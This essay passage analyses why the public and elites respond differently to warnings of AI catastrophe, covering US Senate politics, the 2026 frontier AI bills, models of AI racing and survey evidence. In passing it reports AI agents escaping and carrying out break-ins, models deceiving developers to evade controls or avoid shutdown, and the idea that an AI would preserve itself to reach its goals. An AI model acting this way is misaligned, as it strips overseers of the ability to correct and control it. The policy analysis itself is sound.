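Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Ted Cruz of Texas became chairman of the Commerce Committee. After a hearing with Altman that year, Cruz said it would be catastrophic if China won the AI race, and credited the 2024 election for a Congress focused on "beating China and winning the race to AI" (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). When he introduced a bill for a military AI institute, he called a Chinese victory "catastrophic for American interests" (Sen. Ted Cruz's office, *Sens. Cruz, Cornyn Introduce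 Legislation to Advance Defense Innovation and Artificial Intelligence*). At a later hearing on President Trump's AI plan, he promoted his SANDBOX Act, which would make it easier to use AI where he thought old federal rules stood in the way (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*).

On his podcast, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Musk put the chance at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years. Government Technology reports that Cruz thought the risk worth taking to beat China. PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz* quotes him as explaining that if there were going to be killer robots, he'd "rather they be American killer robots".

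His reasoning depends on the "if", because the size of the risk matters unless someone is certain to build dangerous AI. Take the earlier example of an official deciding whether to race, with its invented scores of plus or minus 10 for who controls AGI and −100 for a loss of control. If the chance of losing control is 20%, racing is better only if the chance of China building AGI anyway exceeds:

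(100 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8) ÷ (100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) = 12 ÷ 28 ≈ 43%

At Musk's lower figure of 10%, the threshold was only 5%. Whether racing makes sense could therefore depend on which of his two figures is used, but Cruz gave the same answer to both.

In June 2025 Cruz's committee tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by making broadband funding conditional on their compliance (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). The attempt had failed by July. State legislators carried on, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified bills in California, New York and Michigan that would make large developers publish their safety plans. California's and New York's have since become law. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, contrasted OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing with the federal government's later opposition to state rules for fear of slowing AI down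 (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

Much of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 Senate hearings comes from who ran them, rather than from senators changing their minds. Blumenthal, a Democrat, ran the 2023 hearings for a subcommittee on privacy and the law. Cruz, a Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee, which held the 2025 hearings. Republicans had also worried about China in 2023, and still did in March 2026, when Senator Jim Banks of Indiana warned that if China won, it would "dominate us" (Sen. Jim Banks's office, *Sen. Banks on AI*, 2026).

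### "Scary as hell"

Senator Cruz, who had led the effort to stop state regulation, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation post in September 2026, according to Lichtenberg. But that same week he told Politico that he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones, as Nellis (2026) recounts in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. He had used almost the same line with Musk the year before.

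Cruz seems to have accepted the danger without changing his conclusion, which makes him a clear example of someone who hears a catastrophe warning in terms of rivalry. But two short quotations don't show what he would vote for, and Nellis, an AI company founder who wants more regulation, was quoting him to attack him. In 2025 Cruz had told two conferences that the US must both speed up AI and manage its risks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*.

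Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, drew the opposite conclusion. He was working on legislation to pause AI development, and his bill with Representative Greg Casar would also ban superintelligence. Of the senators who responded to Coxon, he came closest to the conclusion that people issuing the warnings might expect. In Britain, Lichtenberg reports, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

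Sanders's bill goes further than most voters would if they had a milder choice, and by December other legislators were offering several.

### The bills of 2026

The first of the year's major bills began in June as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The draft would have required companies that develop the most advanced AI and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing its risks, according to ArcaMax. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft for addressing catastrophe and loss of control.

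The draft only partly covered loss of control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the state laws and found that companies would have had to treat some events as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. Unlike the state laws, though, the draft's definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developers to get around their controls. Such deception could be one of the earliest signs that a company is losing control.

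The main dispute was over state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. Obernolte and Trahan responded quickly. On 23 July they and four colleagues, split evenly between the parties, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would let the government suspend a model's development or release. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the bill would override new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

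By 4 December there were three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the FRONTIER Act's critics had won that argument.

| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would require beyond the shared features | Main limitation |
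|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | – | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | – |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; limits on how fast capabilities grow, if the government orders them | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

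The MONITOR Act would introduce licences similar to those Graham and Altman discussed in May 2023. The SAFE AI Act takes up Hawley's idea of suing AI companies, but applies it to actions a model takes without being told to. It is also the only one of the three bills that would give the government power over the pace of development. The AI companies' employees had asked the government in July to prepare for this.

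If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until around July 2028. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. On his forecast, the evaluators would start work after the systems they were supposed to check had already been built.

### Evidence, events or voters

In 2023, senators heard leading scientists give dates and probabilities, and Blumenthal at least came to describe the danger more accurately. The experts' warnings alone led to a framework, a roadmap and a request for research money, but not to a law.

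Events in 2026 seem to have had more effect. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. He noticed it most in Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing security risks from AI. The first draft bill followed in June. Republicans in Congress may have found it easier to support safety rules once their own administration was worried.

The escape of OpenAI's agents can't explain the FRONTIER Act, because OpenAI disclosed it only two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, and they had taken most of the bill's contents from the June draft. The escape could explain parts of the later proposals. A rule that makes developers liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties closely fits the July break-ins, though this isn't proof, because lawyers had been discussing liability for AI since at least 2023. Still,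 an incident gives legislators a specific harm to write a rule about, unlike a probability of extinction.

Voter opinion is a weaker explanation for what the bills contain. The public's strongest objections in 2026 were to data centres, and none of the three proposals is mainly about those. When the June draft came out, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a leading issue for voters. But voters may have influenced the timing of the later bills. After the local votes against data centres in November, legislators in both parties had reason to be seen standing up to AI companies, and a safety bill let them do that without blocking a project that would bring jobs to their district.

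The proposals with the strongest requirements appeared after the July escape, the September warnings and the November elections, so timing alone can't show how much each event influenced them. Bills with stronger requirements didn't attract more Republican support. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors were Republicans, while the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. All three proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

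## Interests: who gains, who bears the harm and who fears a rival

Two people can believe the same catastrophe warning equally and still draw different conclusions, because they differ in how much they stand to gain and what they can do about it. Extinction would kill both an investor and a bus driver, but only the investor is likely to own much of a successful AI company. Security officials also worry that a rival state will build AGI if their own holds back. These differences are the most natural explanation for why the public and elites react differently.

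### A citizen and an investor

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let *p* be the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, *G* the total gain if it doesn't, *s* one listener's share of that gain, and *L* what a catastrophe would cost that listener. Then:

value of AGI to the listener = (1 − *p*) × *s* × *G* − *p* × *L*

Suppose people initially think that AGI has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe and would otherwise be worth 100. A warning raises their estimate of the chance to 10%. It also raises their estimate of AGI's value without a catastrophe to 300, because anything powerful enough to threaten humanity could presumably do a great deal of useful work. *L* stays at 100 for everyone.

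| Listener | Share of the gain | Value before the warning | Value after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 2% | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = +0.98 | 0.90 × 6 − 10 = −4.6 |
| Investor | 20% | 0.99 × 20 − 1 = +18.8 | 0.90 × 60 − 10 = +44 |

The same warning turns the citizen against AGI and makes the investor want it more. With these numbers, anyone whose share is below 3.7% ends up opposed to AGI, and anyone whose share is above about 5.3% wants it more.

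A warning makes the investor better off only if it also raises their estimate of AI's power. If it raised only the chance of catastrophe, the value to the investor would fall from 18.8 to 8. To make up for that, the expected gain would have to rise by more than 60%. The little evidence available doesn't show such a rise. Anthropic's backers valued its existing business at $350 billion both before and after Amodei's January 2026 essay, though they may have agreed on the price early or already shared his view of AI's power.

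The reaction also depends on how much the investor has to lose. An investor who put the loss at more than 380 would like AGI less after the warning, as the citizen does. Someone with children could easily put it that high.

In a world of one such investor and 40 such citizens, AGI is worth a combined +58 before the warning and −140 afterwards. The investor's 44 could not cover the citizens' combined loss of 184. Sharing the gain equally would end the disagreement, but only by turning the investor against AGI too, since all 41 people would then be at −3.4.

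### Owning a share without wanting AGI

The sum measures whether someone wants AGI to exist, but a person buying shares isn't deciding that. If companies will build AGI regardless, the citizen's sum is −4.6 with a 2% share and −10 with none, so the share is worth 5.4 even to someone who wishes nobody would build AGI.

Citizens who own AI shares can still want strict rules, and Anthropic's successful share sale doesn't show that its buyers wanted an AI race. Investors' lack of control over the outcome may explain their behaviour better than the size of their stakes does.

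Most citizens' holdings are too small to change their interests. The median Vanguard customer who bought Anthropic on its first day put in about $1,950. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones cites a value of around $10 million for a 40-year-old American's life. At that value, a rise in the chance of death from 1% to 10% is equivalent to losing about $900,000. To make up for that, the shares would have to be worth about $1 million if all went well, over 500 times what the customer paid.

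People whose living depends on AI have much more at stake, and they seem to see it more favourably. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, about half of those who work in AI supported unrestricted development, although more of them supported heavy regulation.

Fear of AI can also lead people to buy AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models households that buy them as insurance against AI taking their income. In the model, if a sudden leap in AI has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends, compared with 13.3 for other shares. If one in five such leaps killed everyone, those figures would fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because the insurance is worthless to people who have died. The model implies that a warning about jobs should raise the price of AI shares relative to others, and a warning about extinction should bring it back down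 a little.

Households can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't yet exist, so they can't fully insure themselves. Chen's model implies that they may therefore prefer to block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. This result is shakier than the one about prices. Chen acknowledges that it holds only if there is no extinction risk, and the worked example assumes people are much more risk-averse than in the main model. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, also had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline.

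Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a scenario in which AI diverts wages to whoever controls it, and each household's control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. This gives households a reason to build up wealth beforehand, so a warning that AGI is close could lead worried people to save and invest more.

### How much risk is growth worth?

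Jones treats the choice as one for society as a whole. He imagines an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and doubling someone's income always does them the same amount of good, however rich they are, society should run it for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as economists more often assume, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, society shouldn't start in either case.

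Under the second assumption, there is a limit to how much good money can do, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7% for the average American. Jones points out that richer people should be less willing to gamble, because more money does little for them and they have comfortable lives to lose. By his formula, the acceptable risk falls to 0.7% for someone who spends ten times the average and rises to 14% for someone who spends half the average.

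The story about the citizen and the investor has a serious problem, because it counts every unit of gain as equally valuable. Large investors are usually rich, so by Jones's reasoning they should be among the listeners most alarmed by a warning. Their share purchases don't contradict him, because buying shares doesn't decide whether AGI arrives. But money alone doesn't explain why a wealthy founder who does have some control over that, and who believes the risk is 10%, carries on.

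One possible reason is the hope of living longer. Jones's estimate of the risk people would accept in exchange for infinite wealth rises from 7% to 30% if AI also halves death rates, because they would be trading a risk to their lives for extra years of life. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, thought that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Another possible reason is that founders believe a competitor would build superintelligence less safely.

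Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner who cared about everyone would choose. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might refuse to develop AI that can do all human work if some risk remained. If there is no limit to how much good wealth can do, the planner may accept the risk, but would still pay heavily for safety. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety.

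The same two economists, Growiec and Prettner, also argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that a warning could reduce spending on safety. They reason that people can partly make up for their own deaths by having children but can't make up for extinction, so someone who starts to believe in extinction risk becomes more impatient and has less reason to invest in preventing it. If the risk is 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for about 40% less than it would without the risk.

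This matters more for slow, long-term research than for AGI that people expect within a few years, since a benefit ten years away loses only about 10% of its value. The calculation also treats the yearly risk as fixed. Someone who can lower the risk has more to gain from doing so when it is high.

### The official's threshold

An official has to consider what a rival will do. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds AGI if the home state holds back, and *D* the extra cost to the home state of the rival having it. If the home state builds AGI, it faces an expected loss of *pL*. If it holds back, it faces *r* × (*pL* + *D*), because a rival's AGI could also cause a catastrophe. Holding back is better only if:

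*r* < *pL* ÷ (*pL* + *D*)

With an expected loss of 10 and an extra loss of 30, the threshold is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. An official who thinks the rival is more than 25% likely to go ahead should build AGI first. These numbers are also invented, and only the way a warning changes them matters.

| What the warning raises | *pL* | *D* | Hold back if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 30 | 25% |
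| The danger and the rival's advantage, in proportion | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Only the danger of losing control | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Only what a rival could do with AGI | 10 | 90 | 10% |

An official can therefore fully believe a warning and still have no reason to change course. If the technology turns out to be three times as dangerous, and also three times as damaging in a rival's hands, the threshold stays at 25%.

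The type of danger matters too. A warning that nobody could control AGI is likely to make officials more willing to hold back, while a warning that enemies could use it to build bioweapons or break into networks is likely to make them more eager to build it first. The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo fits this pattern, since every danger it described came from AGI in the wrong hands and it proposed several Manhattan-style programmes. Harris and Harris fit it less well. They feared a loss of control but still wanted a lead, probably because they thought China would go ahead anyway.

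The formula assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whoever builds it. If the official thinks a rival's AGI is twice as likely to end in catastrophe, the threshold falls from 25% to 20%. The formula also leaves out the home state's gains from having AGI, which were included in the earlier example of an official racing China. A gain of 5 would halve the threshold to 12.5%, and with a gain of 10 the official would never hold back.

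*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a harsher version of the choice. Military leaders might face a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons if they build them, and a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. They would then build the weapons unless they thought losing control was about ten times worse than losing the war:

0.10 × *L* < 0.99 × *D*, so *L* < 9.9 × *D*

Some models avoid this comparison by treating defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls that unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is less bad than catastrophe, losing a race is less frightening, so racing can be more tempting when the chance of catastrophe is low.

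### When both sides are deciding

The rival's officials are making the same calculation, so *r* depends partly on what they expect the home state to do. Game theorists model both decisions at once.

In a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has only a chance *x* of coming first, which is below 50%. Accelerating against a slower rival therefore gains:

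(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, a country gains 20 by accelerating. When the harm from the shared danger is less than 20, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is more than 20, each country prefers the normal pace if the other keeps to it, but accelerates if the other does. Doubling every payoff doesn't change these choices, just as it doesn't change the official's threshold.

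*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar argument with a different calculation. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an agreement to stop can hold once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%:

1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%

The harm of losing to the other side doesn't affect this figure, because neither side loses the race if both stop. Fear of the rival affects only whether each side trusts the other to stay stopped. Amodei and Musk have both publicly put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could hold.

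Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make it possible to put numbers on that trust. They assume that a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and compare the cost of catastrophe with the value of winning safely. Their formulas give the following results for two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure AGI is possible, when the winner takes everything:

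| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning safely | What each country should do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | Race, even if the other pauses |
| Between 1.6 and 8.9 times | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| More than 8.9 times | Pause, even if the other races |

The boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the prize. A country that is ahead may prefer to pause, while its rival may see a chance to overtake it.

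Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up from November 2023. Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence shows that the fear became respectable, but American officials made their decisions in 2026 mostly in response to misuse.

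Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model the race is already under way and somebody will deploy AGI, so each country chooses only between going first and coming second. A catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, so the harm cancels out of the comparison, and making it worse doesn't deter anyone. The official's formula gives the same answer when *r* is 100%, because the threshold is always below 100%.

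Under nuclear deterrence, a government that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Waiting does not protect it from a rival's uncontrolled AGI.

Tan also shows how a warning can lead the people who take it most seriously to build AGI faster. Suppose a leader thinks their own AGI would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and a rival's would have a 20% chance. Going first then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason to go first. Altman's 2015 proposal that someone other than Google should build AGI reflects some of this logic. If both leaders believe their own AGI would be safer, they both race to build it first.

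Much of the disagreement between these models is about whether either country can still believe the other would stop. AI Frontiers argues that the worse the consequences of racing, the less perfect the inspections need to be. The official's formula supports this if the warning is about control. When the expected loss rises from 10 to 30 and nothing else changes, an agreement is worth keeping even with a nearly 50% chance the rival will secretly break it. But when the rival's advantage also rises just as much, the inspections have to be as good as before.

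Racing could also make AGI more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country gains a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its best systems, and that the rapid self-improvement needed for such an advantage also makes losing control more likely. In the official's example, if a sprint raises the home state's expected loss from 10 to 15 while the rival's stays at 10, the threshold for holding back rises from 25% to 37.5%.

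### Investors who feared the state, and officials who restricted AI

The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors thought talk of doom could lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute their own. The first model can include this as a cut in the investor's share. If the state took half, the value to the investor after the warning would be:

0.90 × 0.10 × 300 − 10 = +17

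That is slightly less than the 18.8 the investor expected before the warning. Investors with no interest in extinction could still have good reason to dislike warnings about it.

The official's threshold fits the American restrictions of 2026 less well. It offers only two choices, and the June export controls were neither, since they reduced what a rival could do with American AI while keeping the United States in the race. It doesn't fit Trump either, who cited a large American lead as a reason not to shut Anthropic down.

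Burnham's call for worldwide limits is easier to explain by national interest. Britain would give up little under such limits, and a catastrophe would harm it whoever built AGI. This doesn't show that Burnham reasoned that way, since a leader who was simply frightened would make the same proposal.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The leaders who make a state's decisions have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues point out that elections every four years can reward an American president for decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. A president who slowed AI down would quickly face complaints about lost growth and China's progress, while few voters would notice if the slowdown had prevented a catastrophe.

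The models also treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. They would put a higher value on *L*, so the warning would turn some investors against AGI as well.

The citizen's share of the gain may also be less than nothing. In Chen's main example, a leap in AI makes the economy 50% larger but halves the household's share of it, which leaves the household with three-quarters of what it had before:

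1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

People who expect to lose work to AGI have reason to oppose it even if the chance of catastrophe is zero. This may be why messages about jobs motivate people more than messages about extinction, and why many people who want AI slowed down don't think it will kill them.

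## Other explanations: trust, professional habits and mismatched evidence

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both worked at Anthropic and both believed that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon gave up unvested shares to resign, and Hubinger stayed. Differences in who gains and who loses don't easily explain why they acted so differently. Trust, professional training, choice of career and knowledge could also affect how people hear a warning. Part of the gap between the public and elites may come from comparing what the public says with what elites do.

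Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares how 5,410 randomly recruited US adults and 1,013 authors and speakers from AI conferences answered the same questions in 2024. Pew heard from too few government experts to report their answers separately, and it did not survey investors, so the conference experts are only a stand-in for elites.

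| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| More worried that regulation will be too lax than too strict | About 60% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well | 62% | 53% |

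The two groups differed in how much they expected to benefit personally from AI, which fits the explanation that people's interests shape their views. But they differed far more about how AI will turn out than about regulating it, so people can be optimistic about AI without opposing regulation.

### Trust

How people judge a warning about AI depends partly on whether they trust the people in charge of it. Someone who thinks companies are reckless and governments incompetent has good reason to expect a catastrophe, while an insider who thinks well of their colleagues may expect to keep the technology under control. The two could disagree about the chance of catastrophe even if they had the same stake in AI.

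Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a nationally representative US survey from 2023. People who had more trust in AI companies, or in AI itself, were less inclined to support restrictions, which ranged from slowing development to banning some advanced systems. Pew found a similar pattern among experts. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. But the private-sector experts also depend on the industry for their income, so their financial interests could also explain the difference.

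Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were, by contrast, more likely to support regulation, presumably because they expected it to work. Someone who distrusts both companies and the government may therefore fear AI but see little point in new rules, like the liberals in Engagious's focus groups who doubted that the government could enforce them. The survey can't show whether distrust of AI companies or fear of AI came first, since people who fear AI may lose trust in its makers.

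Pew's figures suggest that distrust explains little of the gap between experts and the public. The two groups were only 4 points apart on confidence in companies, but 39 points apart on whether AI would be good for the country.

If trust matters, people should react differently when someone else takes charge, even if their own stake stays the same. Rutgers found something like this: Democrats' confidence in AI fell and Republicans' rose after the presidency changed hands, though neither group's stake in the AI industry had changed much. Trust also explains Coxon's resignation better than interests do, because he gave up money after deciding that the companies' safety work was inadequate. Distrust may be one reason why company chiefs did badly as messengers with conservatives.

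### Professional habits

Intelligence officers learn to ask what an adversary could do, and financial analysts learn to ask how much money a company will make. Either group could respond to a warning about AI by answering its usual question.

Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when officials and politicians turn an issue into a matter of survival, which makes ordinary arguments about costs and benefits seem out of place. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers do this when they equate leadership in AI with national security, turning choices that have several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". A regulator can normally weigh a safety test against the delay it causes, but few officials would accept any delay they thought put the country's survival at risk.

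A related idea is threat inflation, presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper endorses the concern that such talk could push China into a race it isn't running now.

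Neither argument shows that security training is the cause. The largest AI companies also used the language of national security when the US government asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025. Amazon, for instance, said that policies promoting "technological dynamism and open markets" best served the country's security, and it had an obvious commercial reason to say so. Companies talk about China because it is an effective argument against regulation, whereas an official may do so out of habit.

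The best evidence for professional habit is that American officials reviewed new models for misuse by people even after OpenAI's agents had escaped. Losing control of an AI system would harm the US no matter who built it, so officials had a national-interest reason to check for that danger too. But they may have had better tests for misuse than for loss of control.

Local politicians, who have no responsibility for defence, seem less sure what AI means for relations between countries. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. When asked how AI would affect international conflict, 26% answered "don't know", as did 24% when asked about war between great powers. These were the highest "don't know" rates in the survey. We would expect this if rivalry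 comes to mind mainly for people who deal with rivals at work.

Some security specialists have resisted the habit, however. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025, including experts from national security institutions. They discussed AI systems that deceive people or avoid being shut down, cautioned against treating competition with China as a simple race, and were sceptical of a Manhattan Project for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which opposes superintelligence, co-hosted and paid for the meeting, so the guests may have been unusually worried about losing control of AI. Their professional habits may still have influenced the proposed remedies, which included a government hub for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

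Habit and interests are harder to separate in finance because both would lead people to respond to the warnings in the same way. The analysts who told Axios that investors cared about revenue and not an AI apocalypse were doing their job, but extinction also gives a rational investor almost no reason to prefer one investment to another.

If professional habit shapes how people hear these warnings, it should still do so when they have no stake in AI. A retired intelligence officer who lives in a country with no AI industry should still ask about the adversary, and a former fund manager with no AI shares should still ask about profits. Nobody seems to have tested this.

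### Who goes into AI

Someone who expects AI to be powerful and beneficial is more likely to work at an AI company, invest in one or advise a government on how to lead in AI. If so, these groups would have held different views before they heard any warning.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 AI experts, found large differences between professions. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Engineers and researchers in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. But only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They may also have become more worried after they entered the field, by talking to worried colleagues.

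AI attracts people who fear it as well as enthusiasts. Jaan Tallinn invested in AI companies because he feared the technology, and Elon Musk backed OpenAI for a similar reason. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 46% of the AI researchers and engineers they surveyed thought AI's present effect on society was negative. They suggest that some of these people stay in the field to steer AI in a better direction.

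People who work on AI may therefore be united less by their hopes for it than by their belief that it matters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The average forecast was 8.06 among experts and 7.25 among the public. A person who thinks AI will matter about as much as credit cards has little reason to fear superintelligence or to invest heavily in it.

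Researchers could test this explanation by surveying students before they choose a career and again several years later. If selection explains the gap, students who go into AI should already have different views, and working in AI should change those views little. If interests explain it, their views should change once they have a salary or shares at stake.

### Knowledge

People who know how AI works might be less afraid because they understand its limits. The same 2026 survey offers some support for this: 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The figure was highest, at 69.8%, among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The researchers recruited them for that record, not because they work in AI, so a career in the industry is unlikely to explain their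 optimism.

The public is more pessimistic than the experts even though it expects AI to progress more slowly. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. So the public's worry can't come mainly from a stronger belief that superintelligence is near.

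The survey of 111 experts suggests that another kind of knowledge, familiarity with ideas from AI safety research, makes people more worried. Of the experts, 63% had never come across the term "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone turns it off. Experts who knew about research on supervising AI systems more capable than people were less likely to think we could always turn off a misbehaving AI (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). The links between knowledge and worry were fairly weak, and some people probably learned these ideas because they were already worried.

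The AI risk specialists in the MIT survey were very worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then change their minds. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions.

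The MIT survey defined catastrophe broadly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may have been more likely to volunteer, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though their threshold was far higher, at 800 million deaths. The survey also didn't include a sample of the public, so it can't show whether the experts were more worried than everyone else.

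The findings give some support to the explanation based on interests. The experts judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and the companies that build general-purpose AI and the governments that oversee them to be the most responsible for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company that slows down to be safe bears the cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit.

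Experts seem optimistic in Pew's sample of conference speakers but pessimistic in the MIT panel. Pew's experts also differed by sex, with 63% of men but only 36% of women expecting AI to be good for the country. Both groups work in the same field, so a difference in technical knowledge probably doesn't explain most of that gap.

People can also share a forecast and disagree about what to do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about how AI would affect the US economy. The median person in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5% a year. But only 13.7% of economists supported a guaranteed job for everyone, which the public favoured. Economists are less likely to need such a guarantee, so different interests could explain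 this disagreement better than different knowledge does.

In the experiments, people became somewhat more worried after reading warnings, and at the Harvard talk those who had heard only a little beforehand changed their views the most. If ignorance caused the public's fear, explaining the subject should reduce it, but the texts and the talk mostly made the case for worry. It would be a better test to give both groups a balanced account of how AI works and check whether their answers converge.

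### Words and deeds

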